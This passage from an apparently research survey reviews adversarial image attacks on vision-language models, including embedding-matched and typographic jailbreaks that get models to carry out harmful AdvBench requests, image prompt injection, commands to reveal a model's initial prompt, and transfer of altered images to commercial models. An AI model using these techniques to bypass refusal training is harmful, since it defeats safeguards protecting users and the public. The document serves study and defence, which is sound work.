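In those tests the typed question contained the instruction, and the picture supplied only its subject. Shayegani and colleagues also tried putting the instruction in the picture. They altered pictures to match images of short written commands and asked the models to read the text. At an ordinary level of randomness, LLaVA both read and followed a command to talk like a pirate in 12% of attempts, but never did so for a command to reveal its initial prompt. When they made the model's answers nearly deterministic, the pirate command worked in 62% of attempts and the command to reveal the prompt in 3%.

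An incomplete match only partly explains why a model may not obey an image that matches an instruction. When shown the target image itself, with the command in plain view, the models were very likely to read it correctly but much less likely to obey it. Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to training, in which developers teach these models to describe pictures and to take instructions from typed text. The models would have been just as unlikely to obey an image whose embedding matched the target's exactly.

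### Matching a whole instruction

In *Con Instruction*, Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025) took up the problem that Bagdasaryan and colleagues had failed to solve. They altered an image until some of its visual tokens, after the projection layer, were close to the word embeddings of a complete harmful instruction. A typical instruction has about 12 tokens, and LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens available to match them. The method requires access to the encoder, the projection layer and the table of word embeddings, though not to the rest of the language model.

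Their main test used the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard collection, and gave the models an image with no typed text. GPT-4 sorted the answers into four groups: irrelevant answers, refusals, superficial answers in which the model agreed to help but offered nothing harmful, and answers with harmful content. Its labels matched those of human judges in about 88% of cases. Geng and colleagues count an instruction as recognised if the answer falls into any group but the first, and as carried out only if it falls into the last. Each model had five tries per instruction, and one success was enough.

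LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters recognised 91.7% of the instructions and carried out 74.2%. The version with 7 billion parameters recognised 42.7% and carried out 27.5%. When the smaller model failed to recognise an instruction, it often described an imaginary picture, such as a close-up of patterned fabric.

The larger model was safer with typed instructions, carrying out 2.7% against the smaller model's 15.6%, but this gave it no protection against the images. Better recognition explains most of the reversal but probably not all of it, because the larger model also carried out a larger share of the instructions it recognised (about 81%, against about 64% for the smaller one). The 13-billion-parameter version of InternVL, another open model, recognised 80.6% of the instructions but carried out 30.9%. Qwen-Audio gave similar results with altered sound clips.

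How often the smaller LLaVA carried out the instruction depended on how closeness between the image and the instruction was measured. The share fell from 27.5% to about 2% with two other measures. Knowing only that the embeddings match is therefore not enough to predict what a model will do.

A person would not mistake these images for photographs, because every search began from random noise and nothing in the method made the result resemble a scene. *Con Instruction* is thus evidence that an image without readable words can work as an instruction, but not that a harmless-looking picture can.

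Geng and colleagues also ran two versions of the attack from *Jailbreak in Pieces* on the same instructions. Across the five vision models, the attacks succeeded on 23% to 43% of the instructions, far below the original 85% on LLaVA, even though one success in five tries was now enough. Geng and colleagues think many instructions do not divide neatly into a harmless question and a picture of something harmful. The original topics may have suited the method.

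### Text drawn in a picture

The same experiments also tested FigStep, a much simpler attack that Gong and colleagues published in 2023. It moves the harmful part of a request into an image as legible text and needs no access to any part of the model. The table gives the share of AdvBench instructions that each model carried out. In the fourth column, the input also includes typed text that does not name the harmful topic, and the results are for the most effective of the three wordings tried.

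| Model | Typed instruction | Matched image alone | Matched image with added text | Text drawn in an image (FigStep) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 15.6% | 27.5% | 72.0% | 71.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.7% | 74.2% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| InternVL 13B | 8.5% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 40.0% |
| InternVL 34B | 4.3% | 42.7% | 60.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen-VL | 1.3% | 59.2% | 76.3% | 75.8% |

The matched images alone did worse than drawn text on all five models, and the same was true on a second collection, SafeBench. With the added text, they did as well as drawn text on two models and beat it by about 5 points on a third and by 13 to 15 points on the two versions of InternVL. But some of that gain comes from the added text itself, which also raised the success rate of typed instructions on LLaVA 13B, to 21.2%.

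So anyone who could type words onto an image could have exploited most of the weakness that *Con Instruction* exposed. These models had learned to refuse typed requests, but not the same requests arriving through the encoder as legible writing or noise. In principle, an embedding match helps an attacker hide the instruction, because a reviewer can read text drawn on an image but not an embedding. Neither study fully demonstrates this benefit, since one uses noise and the other did not test how its pictures look.

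Newer models have closed part of this gap. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models on harmful pictures and on images of harmful text. When the typed question was harmless, nine of the ten refused fewer than 26% of the harmful pictures, while refusal rates for the images of text ranged from 10% to 60%. When the typed text was only a neutral template, refusal rates for the images of text rose to between 61% and 100%. The study attributes these refusals to the model reading the words in the image, which partly reactivates the refusal behaviour it learned on typed text. FigStep's success rates on older models are therefore a poor guide to how current models behave.

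### Aiming at the answer

Other researchers altered pictures until the model produced the output they wanted, instead of matching embeddings. This requires access to the internals of the whole system, but the picture's embedding doesn't have to be close to any particular target.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, searched for images that would make a model begin its answer with a chosen toxic phrase. They succeeded every time on all four open systems they tried. LLaVA needed the smallest image changes, a fifth to a third as large as those the others needed. Attacks on the text input did far worse. On tasks for which the researchers already knew a solution, the better of two text attacks found one only 11% of the time. Carlini and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of small steps between words. However, they used a narrow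 criterion for success, counting an answer if it contained the chosen toxic words.

*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) used a broader test and kept the alterations small. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, an altered picture got LLaVA to make a reasonable attempt at 92% of harmful requests, compared with 4% for an unaltered photograph of the Eiffel Tower. The rate was 76% at 4/255 and only 8% at 2/255. A single picture worked for many requests that had not been used to make it. Unlike the embedding studies, this one achieved a high success rate with a small alteration. However, the pictures had no effect on a model that the researchers had not used to make them.

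Geng and colleagues found weaker results for two attacks of this type. One of them, from *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi et al., 2024), succeeded on between 8% and 38% of AdvBench instructions. Geng and colleagues suggest that it is hard to make one image work for every instruction. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Bailey and colleagues made such an image, though they used a different version of LLaVA and a more lenient criterion for success.

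In informal tests, Bailey and colleagues, like Bagdasaryan and colleagues, failed to bring a picture's embedding close enough to that of a typed prompt. They instead looked for a picture that would make LLaVA answer as if someone had typed a particular prompt, which said that the Eiffel Tower now stands in Rome. They then asked 20 new questions whose answers depend on where the tower is. LLaVA's answers were consistent with the prompt on all 20 questions when it was typed, and on 85% of them with the best picture. Asked which river runs beside the tower, LLaVA named the Tiber. This effect is much harder to achieve discreetly than a jailbreak. The rate fell to 10% when pixel changes were limited to 16/255, and reaching 70% required a limit of 64/255, a quarter of the full brightness range.

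This picture x and the prompt t produce nearly the same output, g(f(x)) ≈ g(f(t)), although their embeddings, f(x) and f(t), are not close. So the fact that an altered picture makes a model misbehave doesn't show that the picture's embedding is close to that of any particular phrase.

### Why compliance means that the match is incomplete

If an image gave the language model exactly the numbers that a typed instruction gives it, the model would have to treat the two alike. *Con Instruction* reports that LLaVA 13B carried out 2.7% of the typed instructions but 74.2% of the images made to match them. If the matches had been exact, it would have carried out only 2.7% of the images too, apart from chance variation. For most of the instructions, then, the image did not give the language model the same input as the text.

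One reason is that the matched visual tokens were only close to the instruction's word embeddings. Another is that the language model also receives the image's other visual tokens. If 12 visual tokens reproduce an instruction, the other 564 are unconstrained, so even an exact copy of the instruction would reach the model alongside several hundred tokens that no typed request contains.

High recognition combined with low refusal suggests that the two depend on the input in different ways. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model grasps an instruction whenever its input lies within a distance R of the typed version, and refuses whenever it lies within a smaller distance r. Inputs closer than r get a refusal, and inputs farther than R get an irrelevant answer. The attack works in between:

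r < ‖f(x) − f(t)‖ < R.

On this account, a search that kept improving the match would eventually make the attack less effective. Geng and colleagues did not test that prediction, and real models will not have such neat boundaries.

Measurements of models' internal activations fit the general idea. Geng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect harmful requests from LLaVA 13B's activations. At one late layer, it was 87.2% accurate on typed instructions and 72.4% accurate on the matched images. Part of that drop occurred because the model failed to recognise about 8% of the instructions at all, so the classifier had nothing to detect. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) examined a direction associated with refusal in the activations of a newer model, Qwen3-VL-32B. Harmful text activated it most strongly, and harmful images only moderately.

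The mere presence of an image can change how readily a model refuses, which complicates comparisons between typed text and images. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white picture to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful typed requests. They tested 17 models, some with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in all. The picture made models stricter in 10 settings and more lenient in 7. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of the harmful requests without the picture and 29.3% with it. In another version with different safety training, the refusal rate rose from 87.2% to 95.4%.

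Geng and colleagues compared their images with typed instructions that had no image attached, so an effect of this kind may explain part of the difference. It cannot explain all of the difference, because a blank picture conveys no instruction and the matched images did. The typed instructions accompanied by an image of plain noise would have been a fairer baseline. Bailey and colleagues' 4% for an unaltered photograph is roughly this sort of control, and most of their effect remains after accounting for it.

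The blank pictures also support the idea that understanding and refusal are separate. In most of the settings, the picture came after the request. These models process their input from left to right, so the picture could not have changed how they processed the request, but refusals still shifted. In one model, Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured how the picture changed the internal state. Adding that change to requests without a picture raised refusals by 21 per 100 requests, and removing it from requests with a picture lowered them by 17 per 100.

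None of this applies to the successful attacks in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, because their targets were pictures. If an input matched its target exactly, the model would respond as it would to the harmful target picture. A model trained to refuse only typed requests might well comply with that picture too, so compliance is consistent with a perfect match. In that case, the fault lies in how the model treats the target picture.

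In both cases, refusal training had not covered the inputs that the encoder can produce, and extending it to them helps. Geng and colleagues gave LLaVA 13B further safety training on a collection that includes images. The share of instructions the model recognised in matched images with added text then fell from 98.5% to 86.0%, but the share it carried out fell further, from 81.3% to 45.2%.

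## Do matches made on open models work on closed ones?

Almost every attack described so far required access to the internals of at least an encoder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the internals of the models behind their main assistants, so an attacker usually has to alter a picture using an open surrogate model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also misleads the closed model. Embedding matches mostly threaten products built on published encoders if altered pictures rarely transfer, but if they usually do, keeping a model's internals secret protects it very little, and a single picture on a web page could mislead many assistants.

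### From one encoder to another

Zhang and colleagues altered photographs to match randomly chosen labels in one encoder, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and then tested the altered photographs on other encoders. The encoders were ImageBind, AudioCLIP and two versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. One version is a transformer and the other is a ResNet-50, an older type of network. The table shows how often each encoder gave the altered photographs the intended label.

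| Encoder used to alter the photograph | ImageBind | OpenCLIP transformer | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP transformer | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both versions of OpenCLIP | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The altered photographs transferred almost perfectly between encoders with the same architecture and almost never between encoders with different ones. But ImageBind's developers started from a transformer version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP's developers started from a ResNet-50 version, so the encoders in each matching pair also have a common origin. That origin may matter at least as much as the architecture, because the AudioCLIP in the table is a partly trained version that is still close to CLIP, and the photographs did not transfer to the finished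 version.

The last row shows that a single photograph can match the same label in two unrelated embedding spaces, so an attacker doesn't need to know which family the target belongs to. However, ImageBind and AudioCLIP were each related to one of the surrogates, so the result doesn't establish that such a photograph would work on an encoder unrelated to any of them.

### Amazon's Titan

Titan is a commercial embedding service whose design Amazon keeps secret. Only 3% of the photographs that Zhang and colleagues had altered on open encoders also fooled Titan. They then used Titan's responses to guide further changes by trial and error. Starting from unaltered photographs, they succeeded 30% of the time, with an average of 20,919 queries per photograph. Starting from photographs already altered on the open encoders, they succeeded 42% of the time, with an average of 18,019 queries, which cost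 about $1.08 per photograph at Amazon's prices. They tested only 50 photographs, so the difference between 30% and 42% could be due to chance. They suggest that either Titan is partly based on CLIP or their approach also works on unrelated encoders.

The matches were weak, with an average similarity of 0.42 between the altered photographs and their intended labels, slightly below the 0.47 between ordinary photographs and their correct labels. Zhang and colleagues stopped each search as soon as the intended label ranked first, which saved money but left the embedding far from its target.

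In their ImageBind tests, a query search that stopped early got the intended label 98% of the time, but a classifier never ranked the target first for images generated from the resulting embeddings. Letting every search run to 100,000 queries raised the average similarity from 0.26 to 0.37, and the classifier then recognised the target in 38% of the generated images. With full access to ImageBind, the average similarity was 0.96 and the classifier recognised the target in 64% of the images. A match that is good enough to change a label may therefore be too weak to mislead other components.

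An attacker searching by trial and error also needs to measure progress after each query. An embedding service makes this possible because it returns the embedding itself, which is what its customers pay for. A chatbot returns only words, which give the attacker much less information.

### Image jailbreaks that worked on one model only

Getting a chatbot to comply with a forbidden request is a harder test than changing a label. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) altered images until a model answered harmful requests. Like Bailey and colleagues, they targeted the model's answer rather than a particular embedding. They tested more than 40 open models, most of them from Prismatic, a collection whose models differ in encoder, language model or training data.

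Every image worked on the model used to make it, even for requests that weren't used in making it. The images had little or no effect on other models. Sharing an encoder or a language model made no difference, and neither did whether the language model had received safety training. Schaeffer and colleagues also made images that jailbroke eight models at once. This took about as many steps as jailbreaking one model, but the images failed on every model outside the group.

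The failures between models with the same encoder are consistent with the g(f(x)) argument. Two such models compute the same f(x) for an image, but process it with different projection layers and language models. The argument requires a target t, and a jailbreak image has none. The image was optimized only so that its f(x) makes one particular g comply, so there is no reason to expect another g to respond in the same way.

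Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for models similar enough for the images to transfer. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how harmful and helpful the answers were. The attacked model's answers scored about 87.5%. The results for its close relatives were mixed:

- **Extra training data.** Three models started from identical weights and saw additional data during training. The image raised their ratings from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.
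- **Longer training.** The researchers attacked a model after one pass through its training data and tested the image on the same model after three passes. The rating was about 40%, against about 30% without an attack.
- **A different order of training.** One model's developers had trained the projection layer alone before training it together with the language model. The image had no effect on this model.

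An image made on eight near-copies of a model worked almost as well on that model as a direct attack would have, except when the target was the model trained in a different order. Few attackers will have eight near-copies of a closed model, but a company that lightly adapts an open model and keeps the result secret may be more exposed than it thinks.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that image attacks transfer poorly because there are so many possible images. A typical text attack has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings, while their images could take about 10²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ forms. A search over that many images can easily find one that exploits the peculiarities of one model, or of eight, without finding a weakness that models have in common. They do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and they say they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods.

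Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, found the same problem in a different kind of model. Meta's Chameleon converts images into discrete tokens, as it does with text, and its developers trained it on both from the start. It has no projection layer connecting a separately trained encoder to a language model. The conversion to tokens blocks gradients, so the researchers attacked a modified version of Chameleon that replaces this step with a smooth approximation. With their best images, the modified 7-billion-parameter model complied with 72.5% of harmful requests that the researchers had not used to make the images.

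None of these images worked on the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon. On LLaVA-1.6 they succeeded on 10.0% of requests, against 8.8% with no attack, a difference of one request out of 80. Strings of optimised text succeeded on up to 41.3% of requests on LLaVA-1.6, but only 6.3% on the larger Chameleon. That model refuses nearly everything, so the comparison on LLaVA-1.6 is better evidence of how well images transfer.

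Some of the images did not even transfer from the modified Chameleon to the original. Images made for individual requests with one approximation succeeded on 70.0% of requests in the modified model and on none in the original. With a different approximation, the success rate fell from 71.3% in the modified model to 47.5% in the original.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Attacks on text and on image classifiers often transfer, so the failure of image jailbreaks needs an explanation. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal representation usually cannot. They start from a network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x) of H numbers and computes its output as

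f(x) = w · φ(x),

where w is a list of weights. A second network computes the same function with different internal numbers. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Its output is therefore

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x).

Suppose that an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ. Both networks still compute the same function, so their outputs change by the same amount and the attack transfers perfectly. Now suppose that the attacker instead adds a vector d directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · d, and the second network's output changes by w · (Qd). The two changes are equal for every d only if

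wᵀQ = wᵀ.

For example, suppose the first network has φ(x) = (0.2, 0.7) and w = (1, 0), so its output is 0.2. The second network stores the same numbers in reverse order, (0.7, 0.2), and has weights (0, 1), so its output is also 0.2. Adding d = (1, 0) to the first representation raises the output to 1.2. Adding it to the second gives (1.7, 0.2), but the output stays at 0.2 because the number that the attack changed has weight zero in the second network.

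Gupta and colleagues also work out what happens when Q is a random rotation or reflection. For a fixed length of d, the most damaging choice points in the same direction as w. The transfer ratio R is the resulting change in the second network's output divided by the change in the first's:

R = (wᵀQw) / ‖w‖².

On average R is zero, because the attack is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

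√(2 / (πH)).

For H = 1,024, the average size of R is about 0.025, so the effect on the second network is typically 2.5% as large as on the first. The average size halves each time H quadruples, but the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially as H grows. With 1,024 dimensions, the chance that R is above 0.1 or below −0.1 is at most about 1.2%.

### Testing the explanation

Gupta and colleagues tested this idea on ten image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Pixel alterations made using some of the classifiers worked about as well, or slightly worse, on the others. Alterations to the internal layers worked on the attacked classifiers but rarely on others. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the classifiers' representations have not yet diverged much there.

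The researchers tested language models with soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before the user's text that need not correspond to any words. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model mostly failed on independently developed models with representations of the same length. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that the researchers had trained further on different data. Their success varied considerably between runs, even on the model originally attacked, which makes the failures harder to interpret.

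The researchers compared the models' representations using cosine similarity and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each model arranges a set of inputs relative to one another. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 between versions of the same Llama model and below 0.05 between independent models. CKA was above 0.99 for the Llama versions but also close to 0.99 for some independent pairs, which is possible because CKA ignores rotations. Two models whose representations differed only by a random rotation would have a perfect CKA score, but an attack on the representation would still be unlikely to transfer between them.

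The last experiments used 16 of the Prismatic models. Text jailbreaks made on two of them succeeded on the other 14 at rates from 0% to 100%, with some sign that they worked better on models that shared a language model. Image representations taken just after the projection layer were dissimilar for every pair of models compared. When the researchers skipped the encoder and projection layer and optimised the visual tokens directly, the resulting jailbreaks transferred. An attacker who can only upload a picture cannot do this, but the result suggests that the projection layer is a large part of the obstacle to transfer. It also fits the finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that changing this layer's training was enough to stop transfer.

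One step in the explanation is open to question, because an altered picture is an input and the simple model seems to predict that inputs transfer. Gupta and colleagues answer that text is the real input of a vision-language model, and that a picture acts more like a direct change to the language model's internal state. This describes LLaVA reasonably well, because its developers added an encoder to a finished language model. It fits Chameleon less well, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not cover models of that kind. They also note that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

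### Making closed models describe the wrong scene

Research on changing what a model reports seeing has gone very differently. According to *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), the leading transfer methods slightly alter a source picture until several open encoders represent it much as they represent a target picture. These methods therefore look for an approximate embedding match in several encoders at once. The paper notes that such alterations also have protective uses, such as making CAPTCHAs harder for AI agents or preventing face recognition, where the person altering the picture often doesn't know which model will process it.

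Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, report the highest success rates on recent commercial models. They paired 1,000 ordinary photographs with randomly chosen target photographs, then altered the ordinary ones using only three versions of CLIP, without querying the commercial models. In one example, models given an altered picture of an ostrich described people riding an elephant.

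The researchers had each model describe both the altered picture and its target. A judge model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success. Under the judge's instructions, a rating from 0.5 to 0.7 means the descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or are missing details. A success therefore shows that the model's description resembles the target scene. The model did not have to follow an instruction or override its training to refuse.

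Across ten commercial models, the average success rate was 77.1% with the usual budget of 16/255. Six of the models also had tests with smaller budgets:

| Model | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 64% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 63% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53% | 67% | 80.9% |
| Grok | 57% | 72% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59% | 71% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25% | 67% | 79.7% |
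| Average | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

Some of these models have published weights, though Nie and colleagues did not use them. Keeping the weights secret does not seem to have protected the other models. The attack's average success rate was 81% on the four models listed in the paper as proprietary (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and 77% on the four listed as open-weight. The rate varied more between individual models. Among 14 other widely used models, it ranged from 49.2% on Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on LLaVA-1.6.

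These success rates fall as the required similarity rises, and for many models they approach zero at the strictest thresholds, because the models usually pick up the target's main subject but often miss its details. In one published example, a picture of a motorboat was altered to match one of sheep in a field. Most models mentioned sheep, but many put them in a truck or trailer, and several mentioned the Yamaha name from the original boat. A few models described altered pictures as surreal, distorted or digitally manipulated.

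The effect extends beyond captions. Nie and colleagues asked six models questions about the original photographs, and altering the photographs lowered the models' average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. The same kind of alteration also changed models' judgments of whether a picture was safe.

Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, and more reasoning did not consistently lower the success rate on either model. On GPT-5.5, the rate was 64% with no reasoning and 70% with high effort. In one case, the model described the target scene only when it reasoned. The six-point rise may not mean much by itself, but one would expect reasoning not to protect the models, because it starts from the visual tokens. If these represent people on an elephant, more reasoning will not recover the ostrich.

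These methods have improved quickly. On the same ten models, six earlier methods had average success rates from 0.6% to 65.5%. Anyone who had tested only the weakest would have concluded that commercial models were almost immune. The negative results on image jailbreaks also depend on which methods researchers tried, so they should be read with the same caution.

### Why changed descriptions transfer better than jailbreaks

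The results do not contradict each other, because the researchers were trying to do different things. The simple model of Gupta and colleagues helps to show why. Suppose that a closed encoder f̃ represents every picture as an open encoder f does, except for an invertible matrix:

f̃(x) = Q⁻¹f(x).

If an altered picture x exactly matches a target t in the open encoder, then f(x) = f(t). Multiplying both sides by Q⁻¹ gives f̃(x) = f̃(t), so the pictures also match in the closed encoder, whatever Q is. The matrix changes the embeddings of x and t in the same way. A vector added to the representation has no second embedding that changes with it, so it needs the much stricter condition wᵀQ = wᵀ.

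The photographs that Zhang and colleagues altered on one version of OpenCLIP did not work on the other, so real encoders are not related this simply. Different encoders probably treat ordinary photographs fairly similarly and altered ones much less so. Making a match in several encoders at once favours alterations that affect all of them in the same way. When amplified, the alterations in Nie and colleagues' examples show recognisable outlines of the target, so the method seems to work partly by adding a faint version of the target scene, which any competent encoder might detect.

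The match also has to make the closed model behave as the attacker wants. Its developers trained it to describe sheep when it receives an embedding of sheep, so an attacker who wants that description only has to get the embedding roughly right. But a jailbreak image has to make the model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker therefore depends on a gap in one model's refusal training, and another model may not have the same gap.

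Accuracy also matters, because changing a single word can make a written instruction lose its meaning, whereas a description can get the number of animals wrong and still count as a success. A match that turns a field of sheep into sheep in a truck may be too imprecise to convey an instruction. This last point is an inference, because Nie and colleagues did not use written instructions as targets.

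The comparison has limits. Nie and colleagues tested commercial models from 2026 with small alterations, while Schaeffer and colleagues and Rando and colleagues tested open models from 2024 or earlier. Rando and colleagues also placed no limit on how distorted the images could look. None of the three studies compared changing a description with getting a model to obey on the same models with the same method. The difference between the two goals is large and has a plausible explanation, but its exact size is unknown.

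Closed models can also comply with harmful requests that are plainly visible in a picture, with no hidden match. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* found that such requests got past the safety training of six leading models. So the poor transfer of optimised jailbreak images is not evidence that closed models handle harmful pictures well.

### Changing the task without breaking a rule

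An altered picture could also make a model do a different but permitted task, which falls between misdescribing the picture and obeying a forbidden instruction. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*. They used publicly available models to alter the picture and left the user's typed request unchanged. They wanted a different model to respond as though it had received another request and another picture.

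One paper reports an attack with a success rate of 66.36% on models whose internals it did not use, an average of 49 percentage points more than four earlier methods. The attack targeted layers in the middle of the language model, where information from the picture and the typed request comes together, instead of matching the encoder's embedding. Targeting these middle layers gave better results than targeting the last ones.

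This result suggests that a picture made on one model can change how another interprets its user's request, which is close to prompt injection. It does not show that image jailbreaks now transfer, because a model can perform a different task without overcoming its refusal training. The experiment also treated the target model's internals as inaccessible, but this does not mean that the target was a closed commercial model.

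Gupta and colleagues point to research suggesting that AI models' internal representations converge as the models grow. If that continues, attacks that now depend on the peculiarities of one model could start to transfer to others. Gupta and colleagues have not tested how model size affects transfer, and the newest models in Nie and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, already have successors.

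## Can a human reviewer see that anything is wrong?

Nie and colleagues changed commercial models' descriptions of images by altering each pixel value by at most 16/255. Papers on such attacks often call changes of this size "imperceptible", which can mean three things: that the change is small according to a formula, that people do not notice it, or that people cannot tell how the model will describe the picture. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a viewer may notice odd noise in a picture of an ostrich and still have no idea that a model will describe people riding an elephant.

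### Small according to a formula

A perturbation budget does not show how many pixel values changed or where they are. Researchers therefore often report other measures as well. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared change over all pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE).

The result is in decibels, and a higher number means a smaller change. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures one small window at a time. For a window x in one picture and the same window y in the other,

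SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)),

where μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² its variance, σₓᵧ the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical pictures score 1. Faint noise lowers the score much more in a patch of clear sky than in a patch of grass, because the sky has almost no variance of its own. A third measure, LPIPS, compares how a neural network responds to the two pictures, and identical pictures score 0.

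Salman and colleagues report an average PSNR of 43 to 47 dB and an average SSIM of 0.980 to 0.985, depending on the collections of pictures and phrases. A PSNR of 43 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 1.8 brightness levels out of 255, and 47 dB to about 1.1, so the changes were small on average.

The largest changes are harder to judge because Salman and colleagues do not state the scale of their pixel values. On average, the most altered pixel changed by 0.09 for one-token phrases, 0.07 for two-token phrases and 0.03 for three-token phrases. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the first two figures exceed the common budget of 16/255, which is 0.063. But software usually rescales pixel values before passing them to CLIP, which makes differences nearly four times as large. If the changes were measured after rescaling, 0.09 would correspond to an original change of only about 6/255. The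 paper's other figures do not settle which scale was used. The average Euclidean change of 0.98 for one-token phrases would give a PSNR of about 52 dB on a 0-to-1 scale, and a higher one if measured after rescaling. The reported PSNR is 43 dB, so the figures probably do not all describe the same pictures on the same scale.

Other researchers report larger distortions. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) gives SSIM and LPIPS for pictures altered within a budget of 8/255. *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, gives the same two measures for three budgets.

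| Source of the altered pictures | Budget | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | No fixed limit | 0.980–0.985 | Not reported |
| *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* | 8/255 | 0.892 | 0.067 |
| *RAID* | 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| *RAID* | 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| *RAID* | 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Neither paper calls its alterations invisible. *RAID* notes that a low LPIPS shows only low measured distortion, and that budgets of 16/255 and 32/255 measurably change a picture's structure. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* notes that a close look reveals the change in a minority of its pictures. In the same paper, trimming a picture by two pixels and resizing it produced an LPIPS of 0.074 and a worse SSIM than the attack did, although such a crop would hardly make anyone suspicious.

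The scores can also differ for changes that people find equally hard to see. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) showed eight people an original picture and an altered one, then asked which of the two a third picture matched. The researchers adjusted the size of each alteration until viewers answered correctly about 71% of the time, which made all the alterations equally noticeable. Alterations based on a network's low-level features still scored worse on SSIM, LPIPS and two other measures than those based on its high-level features. The viewers saw each picture for only a fifth of a second and outside the centre of their vision, so the thresholds do not apply to a reviewer who can stare at a picture. But the experiment does show that no single SSIM value marks the point at which people start to notice a change.

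### Whether people notice

Salman and colleagues describe their changes as "unnoticeable", but they don't report testing this with viewers. Other researchers have run such tests, and the results depend heavily on the kind of change.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports the most relevant test, which used pictures altered to mislead closed vision-language models. Ten groups of viewers each looked at 50 pictures, half of them altered, and labelled each as altered or clean. They identified 42% of the altered pictures at an alteration budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. At the smaller budget they also mistook more clean pictures for altered ones, so some of their correct answers were probably guesses. The viewers knew to look for alterations, whereas someone reviewing ordinary uploads usually does not.

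Having the original to compare with does not always help. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested noise meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. Twenty-six volunteers saw 30 pairs of photographs at each of three noise levels and had to say which photograph in each pair was altered, or whether the two were the same. They did no better than chance at a level of 4/255, but many of them noticed the noise at a higher level. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) likewise found, in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, that people almost always missed the smallest changes and caught larger ones fairly often.

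An attacker who has the model's internals can do damage with a budget of 4/255, as Zhang and colleagues showed with ImageBind and Bailey and colleagues showed with LLaVA. Nobody has tested those pictures on a panel of viewers, but people would probably not notice anything wrong with many of them.

The budget alone is a poor predictor of how visible an alteration is. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* also compared four attacks at a budget of 16/255. Viewers saw 40 pictures, all of them altered, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack and about 30% of those from each of two others. This test ranks the attacks by visibility but does not measure how many altered pictures people would catch. *IAP* (2025) compared two ways of altering a small patch of a picture. When 28 viewers with a background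 in machine learning saw the altered picture beside the clean one, they picked out 94.5% of one kind and 4.2% of the other.

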